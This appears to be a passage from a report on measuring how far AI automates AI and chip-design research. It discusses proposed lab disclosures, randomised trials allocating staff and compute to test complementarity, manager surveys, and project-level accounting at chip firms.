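The measurements are more informative together. If computing's share of spending rises from 60 to 70 per cent, a laboratory may have replaced staff with agents or trained a larger model. A breakdown of computing power by use would show which. Comparing inference for research with inference for customers would also help separate automation from the company's general growth.

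Chan and colleagues point out that most of these figures would show automation only after it had happened. The figures might also barely change when progress speeds up most. If AI did 95 per cent of the work but people still had to choose every research direction, progress might speed up very little. Automating that last task could then speed it up enormously. Companies would collect the figures themselves and might understate automation for fear of regulation, so outside organisations would need to check them. For the most sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry-wide totals.

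The list from Cunningham and colleagues overlaps with this one but follows from the terms in their formula. For the return to research, laboratories would publish their yearly spending on staff, experiments and inference, along with the compute used to train models since 2024. A total research budget with the company's own price index would provide a check. For the last term, laboratories would measure algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes, because a method may help large models more than small ones. The list also includes the share of technical advances that AI produced, which relates to the middle term. That share would be hard to count fairly when a person has an idea and an agent makes it work.

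Most of this is bookkeeping, and it would allow proper growth accounting for the first time. The accounts would still depend on the assumption that managers spend sensibly, which is doubtful when a budget changes 100-fold in six months. Experiments would not need that assumption.

### Allocating staff and computing power at random

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute. In the simplest version, a laboratory divides similar projects into four groups. One group gets the usual resources, one gets twice the staff, one gets twice the computing power and one gets both. Suppose that the groups' progress, with the usual resources set at 100, turns out like this:

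| | Usual computing power | Twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Usual staff | 100 | 140 |
| Twice the staff | 110 | 190 |

If the two gains multiplied, the last group would reach 1.1 × 1.4 × 100, or 154. It reaches 190, so staff and computing power are complements. A result below 154 would mean they were substitutes. The test still works if doubling everything produces less than double the progress, as happens when teams duplicate each other's work.

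Such an experiment would answer the question that Whitfill and Wu could not, and they plan to run randomised trials themselves. It would be expensive because detecting an interaction between two inputs takes about four times as many projects as detecting an effect of the same size from one input. A trial that needed 80 projects to test AI alone would need about 320 to test the interaction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. That would also be more relevant, since AI labour is what laboratories can now increase quickly.

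The trial described earlier, in which randomly chosen teams get a new model before the others, could measure the middle term of the acceleration condition. The laboratory would divide the difference in the teams' output by the gap in ECI points between the two models. A wider gap would allow a much smaller and less expensive trial. If output varies by 30 per cent between teams and a one-point gap has an effect of 9 per cent, the earlier rule of thumb for trial size gives about 180 teams per group. A five-point gap would have an effect of about 45 per cent and need only seven teams per group, but more people would object to being left with the older model.

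The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much progress they would make, relative to now, with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. This would take only a few hours of their time, and their answers could be interpreted in the same way as the experiment's results. A manager who answers 1.2, 1.4 and 2 times as much is describing researchers and computing power as complements, because the gain from doubling both exceeds the product of the separate gains (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68).

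Managers may be as wrong about this as the developers in METR's study were about AI. Doubling the labour is also too small a change to separate some values of σ. In the earlier table, it raises research effort 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58, and nobody can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the answers better (3.2-fold and 4.6-fold), but managers have less experience to base that guess on.

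### What chip firms would have to record

Both lists concern AI laboratories, but the same reasoning applies to chip design. A chip project uses engineers, computing power for simulation and synthesis, and inference compute for AI. It also uses licensed EDA tools, ready-made circuit blocks and outside partners, as when OpenAI relied on Broadcom. A firm that recorded its spending on each of these for every project could do its own growth accounting. Much of this information is probably already in timesheets, licence servers and the software that schedules simulations, but the firm would have to link it to individual projects and design stages.

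A study of chip design would also need a measure of progress that excludes better manufacturing. One option is to run the previous chip's RTL through the same EDA tools for the new manufacturing process. If the new chip does 30 per cent more work per watt than the old one, and the old design would have gained 18 per cent from the new process alone, the design itself improved by 1.30/1.18, or about 10 per cent. This is the nearest equivalent to measuring algorithmic efficiency with a fixed target. It takes some engineering time, because old RTL may need changes before it fits the new process.

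The firm can't tell from spending or from power, performance and area (PPA) whether the project finished sooner. To find out, it needs the start, finish and waiting times of every job, including reviews, repeated checks and respins. If it left out the checking, an AI system that moved work from drafting to checking would appear to have reduced the total work.

Chip firms cannot randomise whole chips, but they could extend the trial suggested earlier, in which a coin flip decides for each failed overnight simulation whether the engineer may use AI. A second coin flip could decide whether the fix gets priority on the simulation servers. If AI shortened the time to an accepted fix mainly when the servers responded quickly, AI and computing power would be complements, and a firm that bought AI tools without more servers would gain little. The trial would somewhat delay fixes without priority.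 A large project may have hundreds of failures to include, enough to detect effects that no comparison of finished chips could show.
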